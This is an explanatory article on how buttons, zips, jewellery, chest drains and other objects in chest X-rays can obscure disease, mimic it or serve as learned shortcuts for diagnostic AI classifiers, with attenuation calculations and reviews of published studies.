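# Clothing, jewellery and fasteners in X-rays as shortcuts for diagnostic AI

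## What are these objects, and how can they mislead a diagnostic model?

Chest X-rays regularly show objects that are not part of the patient's body, including buttons, bra clips, zips, necklaces, and medical tubes and wires. Most also carry a letter L or R to mark the patient's left or right side. Radiologists learn to recognise these shapes and mostly ignore them. Over the past decade, researchers and companies have built computer models that take an X-ray image and return a probability of disease, but these models start with no built-in information about these objects. A model may classify a button as a lung nodule, miss a patch of pneumonia under a metal clip, or come to rely on an object that happened to accompany a diagnosis in its training images. There is much less research on clothing and jewellery than on medical equipment and side markers, even though clothing and jewellery are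 the objects a patient can easily remove.

### How an object gets into the picture

An X-ray image is a shadow. A tube sends a beam through the patient, a detector on the far side records how much arrives at each point, and the places where less arrives appear whiter. For a narrow beam of a single energy the loss follows an exponential law:

I = I₀·exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the X-ray intensity entering the material, I is the intensity leaving it, x is the material's thickness, and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material and the energy of the X-rays. Reference tables usually list μ divided by density, so μ is the listed value multiplied by the density.

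A photon energy of 60 keV (kiloelectronvolts) reasonably represents the middle of a chest X-ray beam. *Tables of X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients and Mass Energy-Absorption Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1995) lists a mass attenuation coefficient of 1.205 cm²/g for iron at that energy. Multiplying this by iron's density of 7.874 g/cm³ gives a linear attenuation coefficient, μ, of 9.49 per centimetre, so a steel fastener 2 mm thick passes exp(−9.49 × 0.2), or 15%, of the beam. The same calculation for acrylic, a common hard plastic, gives 95.5%. The table adds some other materials, using densities from NIST, the US standards institute, for the plastics and tissue.

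| Material, 2 mm thick | μ/density at 60 keV (cm²/g) | Density (g/cm³) | Share of beam that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.593 | 8.960 | 5.8% |
| Steel (as iron) | 1.205 | 7.874 | 15.0% |
| PVC | 0.3325 | 1.406 | 91.1% |
| Acrylic | 0.1924 | 1.190 | 95.5% |
| Soft tissue | 0.2048 | 1.060 | 95.8% |

A metal fastener stands out on an X-ray, while a plastic button is faint. An acrylic button casts almost exactly the same shadow as an equal thickness of soft tissue. Cloth is fainter still. Half a millimetre of solid polyester lets through about 99% of the X-rays, so a shirt tends to vanish from the image while its fasteners remain visible.

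A real X-ray beam contains a spread of energies, and the fraction that metal lets through depends strongly on energy. Two millimetres of iron transmit 0.3% at 40 keV and 56% at 100 keV, while the same thickness of acrylic transmits about 95% and 96%. The same zip can therefore look quite different on two machines with different settings.

When the beam crosses several materials, their μx terms add up in the exponent, whatever their order. A button on the front of a gown, a nodule in the middle of the lung and a clip behind the back all appear on the same flat image, and a single frontal image does not directly record their depth. A lung nodule is a lump of soft tissue surrounded by air-filled lung. A plastic button of similar thickness, lying on the patient's chest, produces much the same grey disc.

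### Kinds of object

External objects are things on the patient that could be removed before the exposure, such as buttons, bra clips, necklaces and zips. Medical devices, such as breathing tubes, chest drains, pacemakers, and the electrodes and wires of a heart monitor, are used for treatment or monitoring and usually have to stay. A side marker is the letter L or R, often with the technologist's initials, that staff place in the image to show left or right. In the literature, "foreign object" means anything in the image that is not anatomy, so a statistic for foreign objects may combine all three.

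The line between these objects and medical devices is slightly blurred. Monitor wires count as medical devices, but in a focus group reported in *Call to Action* (Jin, Gilotra and colleagues, 2022), six managers of X-ray technologists at a New York university hospital said staff can move them aside fairly easily. They said breathing tubes and chest tubes were difficult, and that technologists were often unsure what they could safely move.

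Roy and Santosh (2023) reviewed 29 papers in *Analyzing Overlaid Foreign Objects in Chest X-rays* and divided foreign objects differently, into biomedical and non-biomedical. In their abstract, tubes and devices are biomedical, while coins, buttons and jewellery are non-biomedical, which nearly matches the division between medical devices and external objects. In their introduction, however, they put buttons and jewellery among the biomedical objects, which they describe as harmless, and keep the non-biomedical class for things people have swallowed, such as coins, rings and sweet wrappers. In their close-up pictures, a chain and a ring are non-biomedical and buttons are biomedical. Neither class includes side markers. A swallowed coin is also a different problem from clothing, because it is what the doctor is looking for. A result for "non-biomedical objects" may or may not concern clothing,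 so one has to check which objects were included.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

Most diagnostic models for X-rays are image classifiers, neural networks that turn a grid of pixel values into a score for each disease, typically between 0 and 1. Developers train them on a large set of existing images, each with a label such as "pneumonia: yes". The network scores a batch of images, a formula measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's millions of internal weights to shrink the gap. The process repeats with the next batch. For example, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on up to 24,000 images in batches of 32, going through the whole set ten times. The images came from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,314 chest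 X-rays with labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports.

This kind of label applies to the whole image and does not mark where the disease is. The formula also does not depend on which pixels produced the score. If a bright wire helps to separate the "yes" images from the "no" images, training will adjust the weights so that the score depends on the wire.

The usual measure of the finished model's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 means the model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, and a value near 0 means it ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round.

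In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) stamped symbols onto training images so that each symbol usually appeared with one particular finding. They trained a network on these images, trained it further on clean images, and tested it on 234 chest X-rays. The AUROC averaged 0.992 over five findings when the symbols were on the diseased images, but 0.012 when they were moved to the healthy images, even though the underlying X-rays were the same. With no symbols, it was 0.814, which would not have raised concern. The symbols were artificial marks rather than clothing or devices, and Palepu and Beam acknowledge that they tied them to the labels more closely than a typical dataset would. Still, the experiment shows that AUROC depends on the test set as well as the model. If the test images contain the same misleading pattern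 as the training images, a high score is not evidence that the model has learned to detect the disease.

### Obscuring, mimicry and shortcuts

These are separate failures, and it is easy to run them together because each can begin with the same button.

Obscuring means that an object hides anatomy or disease in front of or behind it. Jin and colleagues print two films of one patient from the same day. On the worse film, heart-monitor wires across the lower right chest cover hazy patches in the lower lobe of the right lung. Those wires are medical devices, but a dense external object would do the same over a smaller area, since 2 mm of steel lets through only 15% of the beam. Obscuring leads a model to miss disease. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the model misses more abnormalities when an object lies over them, ideally with a second film of the same patient for comparison.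 Training can do little to recover detail that the detector barely recorded, so the main remedy is to move the object and repeat the X-ray.

In mimicry, the object itself looks like disease. JF Healthcare, a company that runs a telemedicine platform in China, says that buttons resemble nodules on chest X-rays and that junior radiologists may report them as such. The attenuation figures above explain the likeness. A test for mimicry should count false alarms in healthy patients with buttons over their lungs. The X-ray often still shows enough to tell a button from a nodule, such as a crisp rim or three more buttons in a line below it, so more training examples, or software that finds the objects first, could plausibly help.

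A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease, and that stops predicting the label elsewhere. Palepu and Beam describe a pneumonia model that relied on the watermark identifying the hospital. Hospitals treat different kinds of patients, with different rates of pneumonia, so the watermark helped predict the label. It no longer helps at a hospital with a new watermark or none. Medical devices can also be shortcuts, as chest drains are for models that detect a collapsed lung.

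A watermark can lie outside the lungs and doesn't look like disease, so tests for obscuring and mimicry would both miss it. Detecting its effect requires separating the object from the diagnosis, for example by scoring diseased patients without the object and healthy patients with it. The remedy is then mainly to change the training images or the training method. Removing the object from a single image can even make the prediction worse. If a model has learned to associate necklaces with healthy patients, removing a healthy patient's necklace would raise the disease score.

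Telling mimicry from a shortcut can take some care. Suppose a model reports disease on a healthy patient's X-ray that shows a button over the lung. If the error occurs because the button looks like a nodule, moving the button to the shoulder should correct it. If buttons were associated with the disease in the training data, the error may persist wherever the button is.

### How common are they?

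Published figures differ a good deal, largely because they count different things.

JF Healthcare reports that nearly one third of the chest X-rays that township hospitals upload to its platform are unfit for diagnosis, and that interference from foreign objects is the largest cause. The one third covers every kind of defect, and the company gives no separate share for objects, no total number of films and no dates. The figure also leaves out films that showed an object such as a button but were still good enough to diagnose. It is unclear whether the figure counts medical devices, which the company excluded when it annotated object-CXR, its public dataset of 10,000 images. Half of those images contain foreign objects, but the company chose that proportion, so it does not show how common the objects are in practice.

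Jin and colleagues audited 500 portable (bedside) chest X-rays of adult inpatients over two weeks in July 2021. Radiology residents judged 231 of them (46%) problematic, including films where the patient was rotated or part of the chest was outside the picture. Objects obscured anatomy on 116 films, which is half of the problematic ones and 23% of all 500. The residents recorded an object only if it hid a significant amount of anatomy or a critical area, so a small button in a harmless spot would not have counted. Wires and tubes did count, and the audit does not separate them from clothing. Since many hospital inpatients are on monitors, clothing probably did not make up most of the 116.

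The same audit found that 48% of the problematic films came from the night shift, between midnight and 8 a.m. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a higher error rate at night, but they do not report how many of the 500 films each shift took, so readers cannot calculate the error rates.

*Technical Quality and Diagnostic Impact of Chest X-rays in Tuberculosis Screening* (Ajlan, 2024) provides the most direct count of external objects. It examined 250 films from five Saudi clinics that screen migrant workers. Clothing, including metal parts such as zips, lay over the lungs on 46 films (18%), and other metal appeared on 6 (2%). The share of films with clothing ranged from 4% at one clinic to 36% at another, which suggests that it depends heavily on each clinic's routine for undressing patients. Four in five patients were men, so the sample probably understates how common bra clips are.

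Ajlan judged 34 of the 250 films non-diagnostic, but clothing does not explain them. All 34 came from one clinic, where most films were overexposed, and 33 of them had more than one fault. The clinic with the most clothing on its films had no non-diagnostic films. Radiologists therefore seem able to read films quite well despite objects such as zips, but Ajlan did not test whether a model can.

Roy and Santosh give a similar overall figure, about 20% of images, for a database from tuberculosis screening of high-risk groups in London. They label these objects non-biomedical, but the targets of the study that used the database included pacemakers and wires as well as buttons, bra clips and jewellery, so the 20% may well include some medical devices. *Assessment of image rejection in digital radiography* describes a survey of 62 radiographers in the United Arab Emirates, which is weaker evidence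 still. In that survey, 21% named artefacts as the common reason for repeating an X-ray, compared with 48% who named positioning, but these figures are based on the radiographers' opinions and not on a review of films.

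## How could a button or a necklace come to predict a disease?

Buttons and pneumonia can be correlated in a set of training images, even though neither causes the other, if a third factor affects both. One such factor is where the X-ray was taken. Someone who walks into a mobile screening unit is probably healthy and may keep a shirt on, while someone in a hospital bed is more likely to be ill and is probably wearing a gown. If a dataset includes X-rays from both places, clothing carries some information about disease, even though none of that information comes from the lungs.

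A circumstance such as the hospital, department or urgency can link a button or necklace to a disease only if it changes how often the object appears and is also associated with a different rate of the disease. There is plenty of data on how disease rates vary with these circumstances, but very little on how clothing and jewellery vary with them.

### Place of care, urgency and sex

The best evidence that clothing on X-rays varies with place comes from Ajlan's five Saudi screening clinics, where the share of films showing clothing ranged from 4% to 36%. The exact range is uncertain because each clinic contributed only 50 films. Ajlan found abnormalities in 9 of the 250 people, too few to see whether disease varied along with clothing, and the sample included no hospital wards for comparison.

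Hospitals can be much stricter. *No Value for Routine Chest Radiography in the Work-Up*, a study of women with cervical cancer, describes a protocol under which patients bared the upper body, took off their jewellery and kept long hair out of the way. Images taken like that should show almost no external objects. It is plausible that people tend to stay dressed for screening and wear gowns in hospital, but nobody has measured this across sites, and some clinics that screen visa applicants also have people strip to the waist and put on a gown.

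Urgency could make clothing more or less likely to appear in an X-ray. Staff in a hurry may take the X-ray through whatever the patient arrived in, or they may already have cut the clothes off. The nearest evidence is the New York audit of bedside films, where nearly half of the problematic films came from the night shift. *Are night-shift technologists operating in the dark?* (Morton, 2022) reports that 28% came from the day shift and 24% from the evening. The audit did not count clothing separately, so the idea that urgency links clothing to disease is a guess.

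At first, sex seems a more likely link between clothing and disease. Bra clips appear almost only on women, so if a disease is more common among the men in a dataset, a clip predicts its absence. Whether a clip appears also depends on where the image was taken. According to *Effect of wearing a brassiere during low-dose chest CT*, many institutions have women remove their bras before a chest CT, though letting women keep them on can spare embarrassment. The same trade-off presumably applies to ordinary X-rays.

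The clip adds little, though, if the anatomy already shows the patient's sex. In *Radiology "forensics"*, Yi, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell male from female on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks got an AUROC of 1.0, and 0.98 on 662 images from China. Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Can Predict Sex on Chest X-ray* reports a similar result by David Li of the University of Ottawa, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on images from the training collections and up to 0.95 on images from other collections.

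Clothing may have contributed to these scores. Li's heat maps highlighted the middle of the chest, the upper ribs, and the lower chest and diaphragm, and a bra band also crosses the lower chest. In Yi and colleagues' study, the AUROC for children was only 0.91, which is consistent with both children's more similar anatomy and fewer of them wearing bras.

### Two sites in one dataset

Pooling images from several sites can create a correlation that exists at none of them. Suppose a screening clinic contributes 1,000 images, of which 5% are from patients with the disease and 60% show a fastener such as a zip. A hospital contributes another 1,000, of which 40% are from patients with the disease and 5% show a fastener. Within each site, fasteners and disease are independent.

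| | Diseased, fastener | Diseased, no fastener | Healthy, fastener | Healthy, no fastener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 30 | 20 | 570 | 380 |
| Hospital | 20 | 380 | 30 | 570 |
| Pool | 50 | 400 | 600 | 950 |

At the clinic, 5% of people have the disease, both among those with a fastener (30 of 600) and among those without (20 of 400). At the hospital, the rate is 40% in both groups. But when the images from both sites are pooled, disease is present in 7.7% of those with a fastener (50 of 650) and 29.6% of those without (400 of 1,350).

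Now take a model that detects fasteners and nothing else, and gives images without one the higher disease score. To get its AUROC, draw one diseased and one healthy image at random:

- The diseased image has no fastener and the healthy one does, so the model ranks them correctly: (400/450) × (600/1,550) = 0.344.
- The two images are alike, so the model gives them equal scores: 0.588. Ties count half, which adds 0.294.

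The total is 0.638. The same model scores exactly 0.50 on the clinic's images alone or the hospital's alone. It cannot detect disease, but testing it on the pooled images would make it appear to have some ability to do so.

This model gives a higher score when an X-ray shows no fastener, so a developer who looks through its false alarms for a suspicious button will find ordinary chests with nothing on them. The model underestimates the risk for the 20 diseased hospital patients who kept a fastener on, putting it at 7.7% when the rate among hospital patients is 40%. If the clinic starts handing out gowns, the model will put everyone there at 29.6%, although only 5% are ill.

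For two sites of equal size, the covariance between fastener and disease in the pool is

¼ × (f₁ − f₂) × (d₁ − d₂)

where f is the share of images with a fastener at each site and d is the share with disease. In the example this is ¼ × 0.55 × (−0.35) = −0.048. If the sites have the same dress practice, or the same disease rate, the product is zero and there is nothing to learn. If the sicker site is the one where people stay dressed, the sign flips and the presence of a fastener becomes the warning.

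The fastener helps predict the disease only because it is a rough sign of where the X-ray came from. A model that could identify the site outright would score 0.75 on the same pool.

These numbers are invented, and the 60% is far above the highest rate Ajlan found in any clinic, which was 36%. At 36%, the fastener-only model scores 0.58, and at the average rate of 18% it scores 0.53. So clothing on its own may well be a weak shortcut in a dataset like this one, unless dress practices differ more than they did among those five clinics.

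### Why training picks up a fastener

A correlation in the data can do harm only if the model learns it. The simplest case is a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. With the usual loss function, each training step subtracts from each feature's weight an amount proportional to the average of (p − y)·x, where p is the predicted probability, y is 1 for a diseased image and 0 for a healthy one, and x is the feature's value.

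Suppose the model starts by predicting the base rate, 22.5%, for every image in the pool, and let x be 1 if there is a fastener and 0 if not. The average is then 0.225 × 0.325 − 0.025 = 0.048, the covariance from above with its sign reversed, so the first step gives the fastener a negative weight. If the feature has twice the contrast, so that x is 2 instead of 1, the step in the weight is twice as large. The weight also multiplies a value twice as large, so the score moves four times as far. Early in training, a metal zip therefore has a larger effect on the score than a faint haze in the lung, even if the haze is the better guide to disease.

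A real network has many layers, and it has to learn to detect a feature before it can use it. This probably also favours the zip, which has hard edges and looks much the same in every patient, while pneumonia has no fixed shape or location.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial datasets with a "core" feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a less reliable feature that they amplified. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the less reliable feature than on the core one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were nearly free of it, so in the weighted-sum model above, the zip's early advantage should mostly disappear with long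 training, but it may persist in a network with nonlinear layers.

A button may have plenty of contrast, but its small size puts it at a disadvantage as a shortcut. In a test with pictures of a circle and a square, Hermann and colleagues found that ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was the poorer guide to the label. Diagnostic models commonly shrink X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels. If the image spans 40 cm, a 1 cm button is between five and six pixels wide and covers about 0.05% of the picture.

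Small marks can still win. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used images of handwritten digits with a 3 × 3-pixel patch in one corner. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the patch appeared on 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones. Their analysis breaks the network's output into separate components, each with its own learning speed. For a very wide network, the error left in component i after training time t is

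exp(−ηλᵢt) × the error at the start

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ, the eigenvalue, measures how readily the network learns that component. When one component has twice the eigenvalue of another, it has shed 99% of its error by the time the slower one has shed 90%. In the digit images, the components with large eigenvalues were concentrated on the patch. Lim and colleagues also prove, for linear networks, that features shared by the largest groups of training images keep more influence on the output after training has finished.

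The patch is a fair stand-in for a button, but it covers more than twenty times as much of its image and is much more strongly correlated with the label. In the worked example, fasteners appear on 11% of diseased images and 39% of healthy ones, compared with 5% and 95% for the patch.

Whether such a feature does harm also depends on how hard the disease is to see. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), which includes tests on medical images, reports that spurious features hurt a network only when they are easier to learn than the real ones. *Complexity Matters* (2024) adds that simpler spurious features slow a network's learning of the real ones and remain in the network even after it has fully learned those. If so, a zip should harm a pneumonia detector more than a detector of grossly enlarged hearts, which are easier to see.

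### What hospital data show

None of the studies below recorded what patients were wearing. They show that models can detect where and how staff took an X-ray, and of whom, and that this information can account for a good part of a model's score.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to reproducing the two-site example with real hospitals. In its data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH ones.

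At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network scored 0.815, about as well as it did within Mount Sinai. The pooled figure of 0.931 was misleading, so the drop to 0.815 doesn't show a failure to transfer, though people sometimes cite it as one.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the disease rates at the two hospitals. Each training cohort had 20,000 X-rays, half from each hospital, and 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled data from the two hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score was 0.641. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue, because nothing else about the cohorts was meant to differ. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia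 and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Part of the gap between the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% came from labelling. The Mount Sinai software counted an image as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. A shortcut predicts the label, so a zip could come to predict how a hospital reports X-rays just as easily as it could predict disease.

Clothing was not necessary to identify the hospital. A separate network, trained to name the source, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Side markers helped, but when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cut an 8 × 8-pixel square from the centre of each image. Given only that square, a network identified which of four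 public collections the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Removing all patients' clothing would therefore not hide the hospital. If a model depends on the site, researchers would have to test clothing separately to know whether it is a cause.

Compton and colleagues also measured how pooling images from different hospitals affects accuracy. They trained models on one hospital's images, then on two hospitals' together, and tested both sets of models on images from both hospitals. They split the patients into four groups, the diseased and the healthy at each hospital, and tracked accuracy in the group where it was lowest. Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the rest, as expected if the models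 were using the shortcut. The extra data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

Using X-rays from only one hospital doesn't solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished bedside X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used different makes of scanner, and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

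A shortcut based on care can keep working at another hospital. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post about the same project, shows heat maps in which the word PORTABLE on the image raised the score for an enlarged heart. Hospitals everywhere take portable X-rays of people too sick to leave their beds, so the cue would still work at a new hospital, though it gives the doctor no information about the heart. Gowns could have the same effect. If inpatients wear them at most hospitals, a model that treats the absence of buttons and jewellery as a bad sign might pass a test at an outside hospital but be useless on a ward where everyone is in a gown.

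In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tried to predict 20 things from 23,602 hip X-rays: fracture, 5 facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, so something in the image is associated with the order's priority. The AUROC for fracture was 0.78 using the image and 0.89 using the hospital variables alone.

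Badgeley and colleagues then retested the fracture model on sets where the patients without fractures resembled those with them:

| Patients matched on | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model was guessing. Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem entirely.

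Not all fracture detectors work like this. In the preprint of the study, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) explain that they used a network trained on everyday photographs to summarise each image as ten numbers, then fitted the fracture model to those numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A summary that short is unlikely to preserve a thin crack in a bone. The researchers ran the same test on a hip-fracture model from Adelaide, which used much sharper images cropped to the joint, and it scored 0.99 both before and after matching. The test was easier to pass because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and those variables were more weakly linked to fracture, but a model that relied mainly on such links would still have scored lower after matching.

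In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) asked how much of a chest X-ray model's performance overlaps with what a doctor could already know from the patient's history. Using MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays linked to hospital records, they trained text classifiers on discharge notes from earlier admissions. Without any images, the classifiers predicted the labels of later X-rays with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.77. For the label "support devices", which includes tubes and pacemakers, the AUROC was 0.68. This result shows a link between a patient's history and the medical devices in the picture, but no one has published an equivalent figure for buttons or necklaces.

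Wang and colleagues next paired each diseased image with a healthy one whose notes implied nearly the same risk. The image model's AUROC fell for all 13 labels, including from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and from 0.879 to 0.722 for a collapsed lung. They leave open whether this happened because the model had been inferring the patient's history from the image or because healthy people with worrying histories have X-rays that really are harder to tell from diseased ones.

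A second analysis suggests that harder cases explain part of the first drop. Wang and colleagues reweighted the images instead of discarding them, so that history no longer predicted the label. The drop was smaller, and statistically significant for only 6 of the 13 labels. They did not trace either drop to particular marks in the images, so the cause could be devices, scanners, clothing or the patients' anatomy.

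## What do drains, wires and side markers show about learned shortcuts?

Researchers have tied chest drains to diagnostic models' errors more firmly than any other object. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain, a tube that lets the air out. If a pneumothorax has a drain, someone has already diagnosed it. A model that has learned to detect drains can therefore score well on a hospital's past images but still miss collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed.

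Drains and heart monitor wires are medical devices. None of the experiments on drains, wires and side markers recorded clothing or jewellery, so they can only suggest how a model might respond to a button.

### Chest drains

The best-known result comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which tested a reproduction of CheXNet, a 2017 chest X-ray model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Four in five had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

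The model's positive predictive value, the share of its pneumothorax alarms that were correct, was 0.90 for the group with drains and 0.60 for the group without. This gap exaggerates the difference in performance because the group with drains was four times as large. If both groups were compared with the same negative images (those without pneumothorax) and the model detected the same fraction of each group, a value of 0.90 for the first would imply 0.69 for the second. AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is, so the AUROCs of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without are better evidence of the difference.

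Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on CheXpert. Two data science students labelled drains on the CheXpert test images, and a radiologist had labelled the NIH ones. Every test set had 300 images with neither pneumothorax nor a drain, plus 300 with pneumothorax. Only the share of drains among the pneumothorax images varied. These are the results after training on 24,000 images:

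| Pneumothorax images in the test set | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| 150 with a drain, 150 without | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All 300 without a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

More training data helped only a little. On CheXpert, the gap between the top and bottom rows was 0.104 with 4,000 training images and 0.080 with 24,000. The gap was wider on the NIH images, which came from a different hospital and were not used in training. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a test at a second hospital will not expose this shortcut unless the testers separate images with drains from those without. *Beyond Distribution Shift* also closely reproduced the original NIH result, using drain labels from a detector trained on MIMIC-CXR.

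Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran CheXNet on about 6,250 X-rays from a Munich hospital, taken with patients lying on their backs. Of these, 1,476 showed a pneumothorax on one side. Chest tubes appeared in 73% of the pneumothorax images and 13% of the others. The share with tubes ranged only from 72% to 76% across pneumothorax sizes, which argues against the suggestion that pneumothoraces with drains might simply be easier to see, perhaps because doctors drain the large ones.

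Rudolph and colleagues then compared pneumothoraces without a tube with negative images that had one. The AUROC was 0.593 for small pneumothoraces, 0.483 for medium ones and 0.550 for those more than 2 cm deep, all close to guessing. In the opposite comparison, with tubes only on the pneumothorax images, the AUROC ranged from 0.801 to 0.875. A tube therefore seems to have raised the model's score by about as much as a large pneumothorax did. The first comparison is stronger evidence than a simple split by drain, because the tube appears only in images without the disease.

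The same model was also tested on 563 upright X-rays from the emergency unit, none of which showed a tube. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the consensus of three radiology residents and 0.837 for three residents from other specialties. A pneumothorax detector would be most useful in an emergency unit, since few patients there have had treatment yet.

How much a model relies on drains depends on its training. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested two prototypes on images from the same Munich hospital. The first had an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without. The second, trained on images in which people had outlined every pneumothorax, scored 0.892 and 0.831. Rueckel and colleagues also warn that some of the negative images with tubes may contain a little trapped air that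 no radiologist could see. That would make the models' performance look somewhat worse than it is in the hardest comparison in the Munich data, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from above 0.8 to near 0.5.

### Do newer models rely less on drains?

More recent chest X-ray models often learn from images and radiologists' reports together. Such a model can then check for a disease without further training, by measuring whether an image matches a phrase such as "Chest Pneumothorax" better than "Chest No Findings". In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models using an adjusted precision-recall score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another collection, so it had little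 performance to lose on images without drains.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) left MedCLIP's image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its internal outputs, using the NIH pneumothorax labels. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. That gap of 0.028 is about a sixth of the one in the original study, but the two gaps probably do not measure the same thing, so the smaller one is weak evidence that newer models largely avoid the problem.

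The difference lies in the negative images. If two groups of diseased images face the same negatives, the overall AUROC has to equal the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by their size. The first Munich prototype fits this rule: tubes appeared in 74.9% of its pneumothorax images, and

0.749 × 0.767 + 0.251 × 0.601 = 0.725

which matches the reported 0.726 apart from rounding. In the MedCLIP study, 1,692 pneumothorax images had drains and 973 did not, so the average should be 0.830. The reported overall figure is 0.839. This suggests that Pedersen and colleagues compared pneumothoraces with drains only with negatives that also had drains, and likewise for the images without. Within each comparison the drain is then the same on both sides and cannot help the model. Even a model that detected drains and nothing else would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

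The drain labels are also doubtful. They build on a set from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), for which two people without medical training labelled 3,543 NIH images, all with a pneumothorax. Those labels seem good, since the best detector trained on them had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets of a radiologist's labels. But for images without a pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used the output of a detector that Sourget and colleagues had trained on this set.

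That detector marked 10,494 of the 22,931 negative test images (46%) as having a drain. The Munich figure was only 13%, even though those patients were ill enough to be X-rayed lying down, so many of the 10,494 are probably false. Pedersen and colleagues also examined five images by eye and found that three labelled "no drain" had small drains. They had picked these images because they stood out, so three in five is not an estimate of the overall error rate. Both kinds of error mix images with and without drains, which would make a real gap between the two groups look smaller.

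The classifiers were also poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the images given a probability of 0.7 have the disease. These classifiers were overconfident, though slightly less so on images with drains. In the earlier test without extra training, MedCLIP gave nearly every image a probability close to 0.5. Neither fault affects AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but both would mislead a doctor who took the probabilities literally.

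The network's confidence rises sharply in its last few blocks of layers, which Pedersen and colleagues see as another sign of a shortcut. Boland and colleagues had seen a similar late rise with artificial marks. However, confidence rose for pneumothoraces both with and without drains, as it might if the network were detecting the disease itself. The MedCLIP study therefore does not establish whether the network relies on drains, but the gaps that Sourget and colleagues found suggest that the newer models still do.

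### Drains, wires and the gap between men and women

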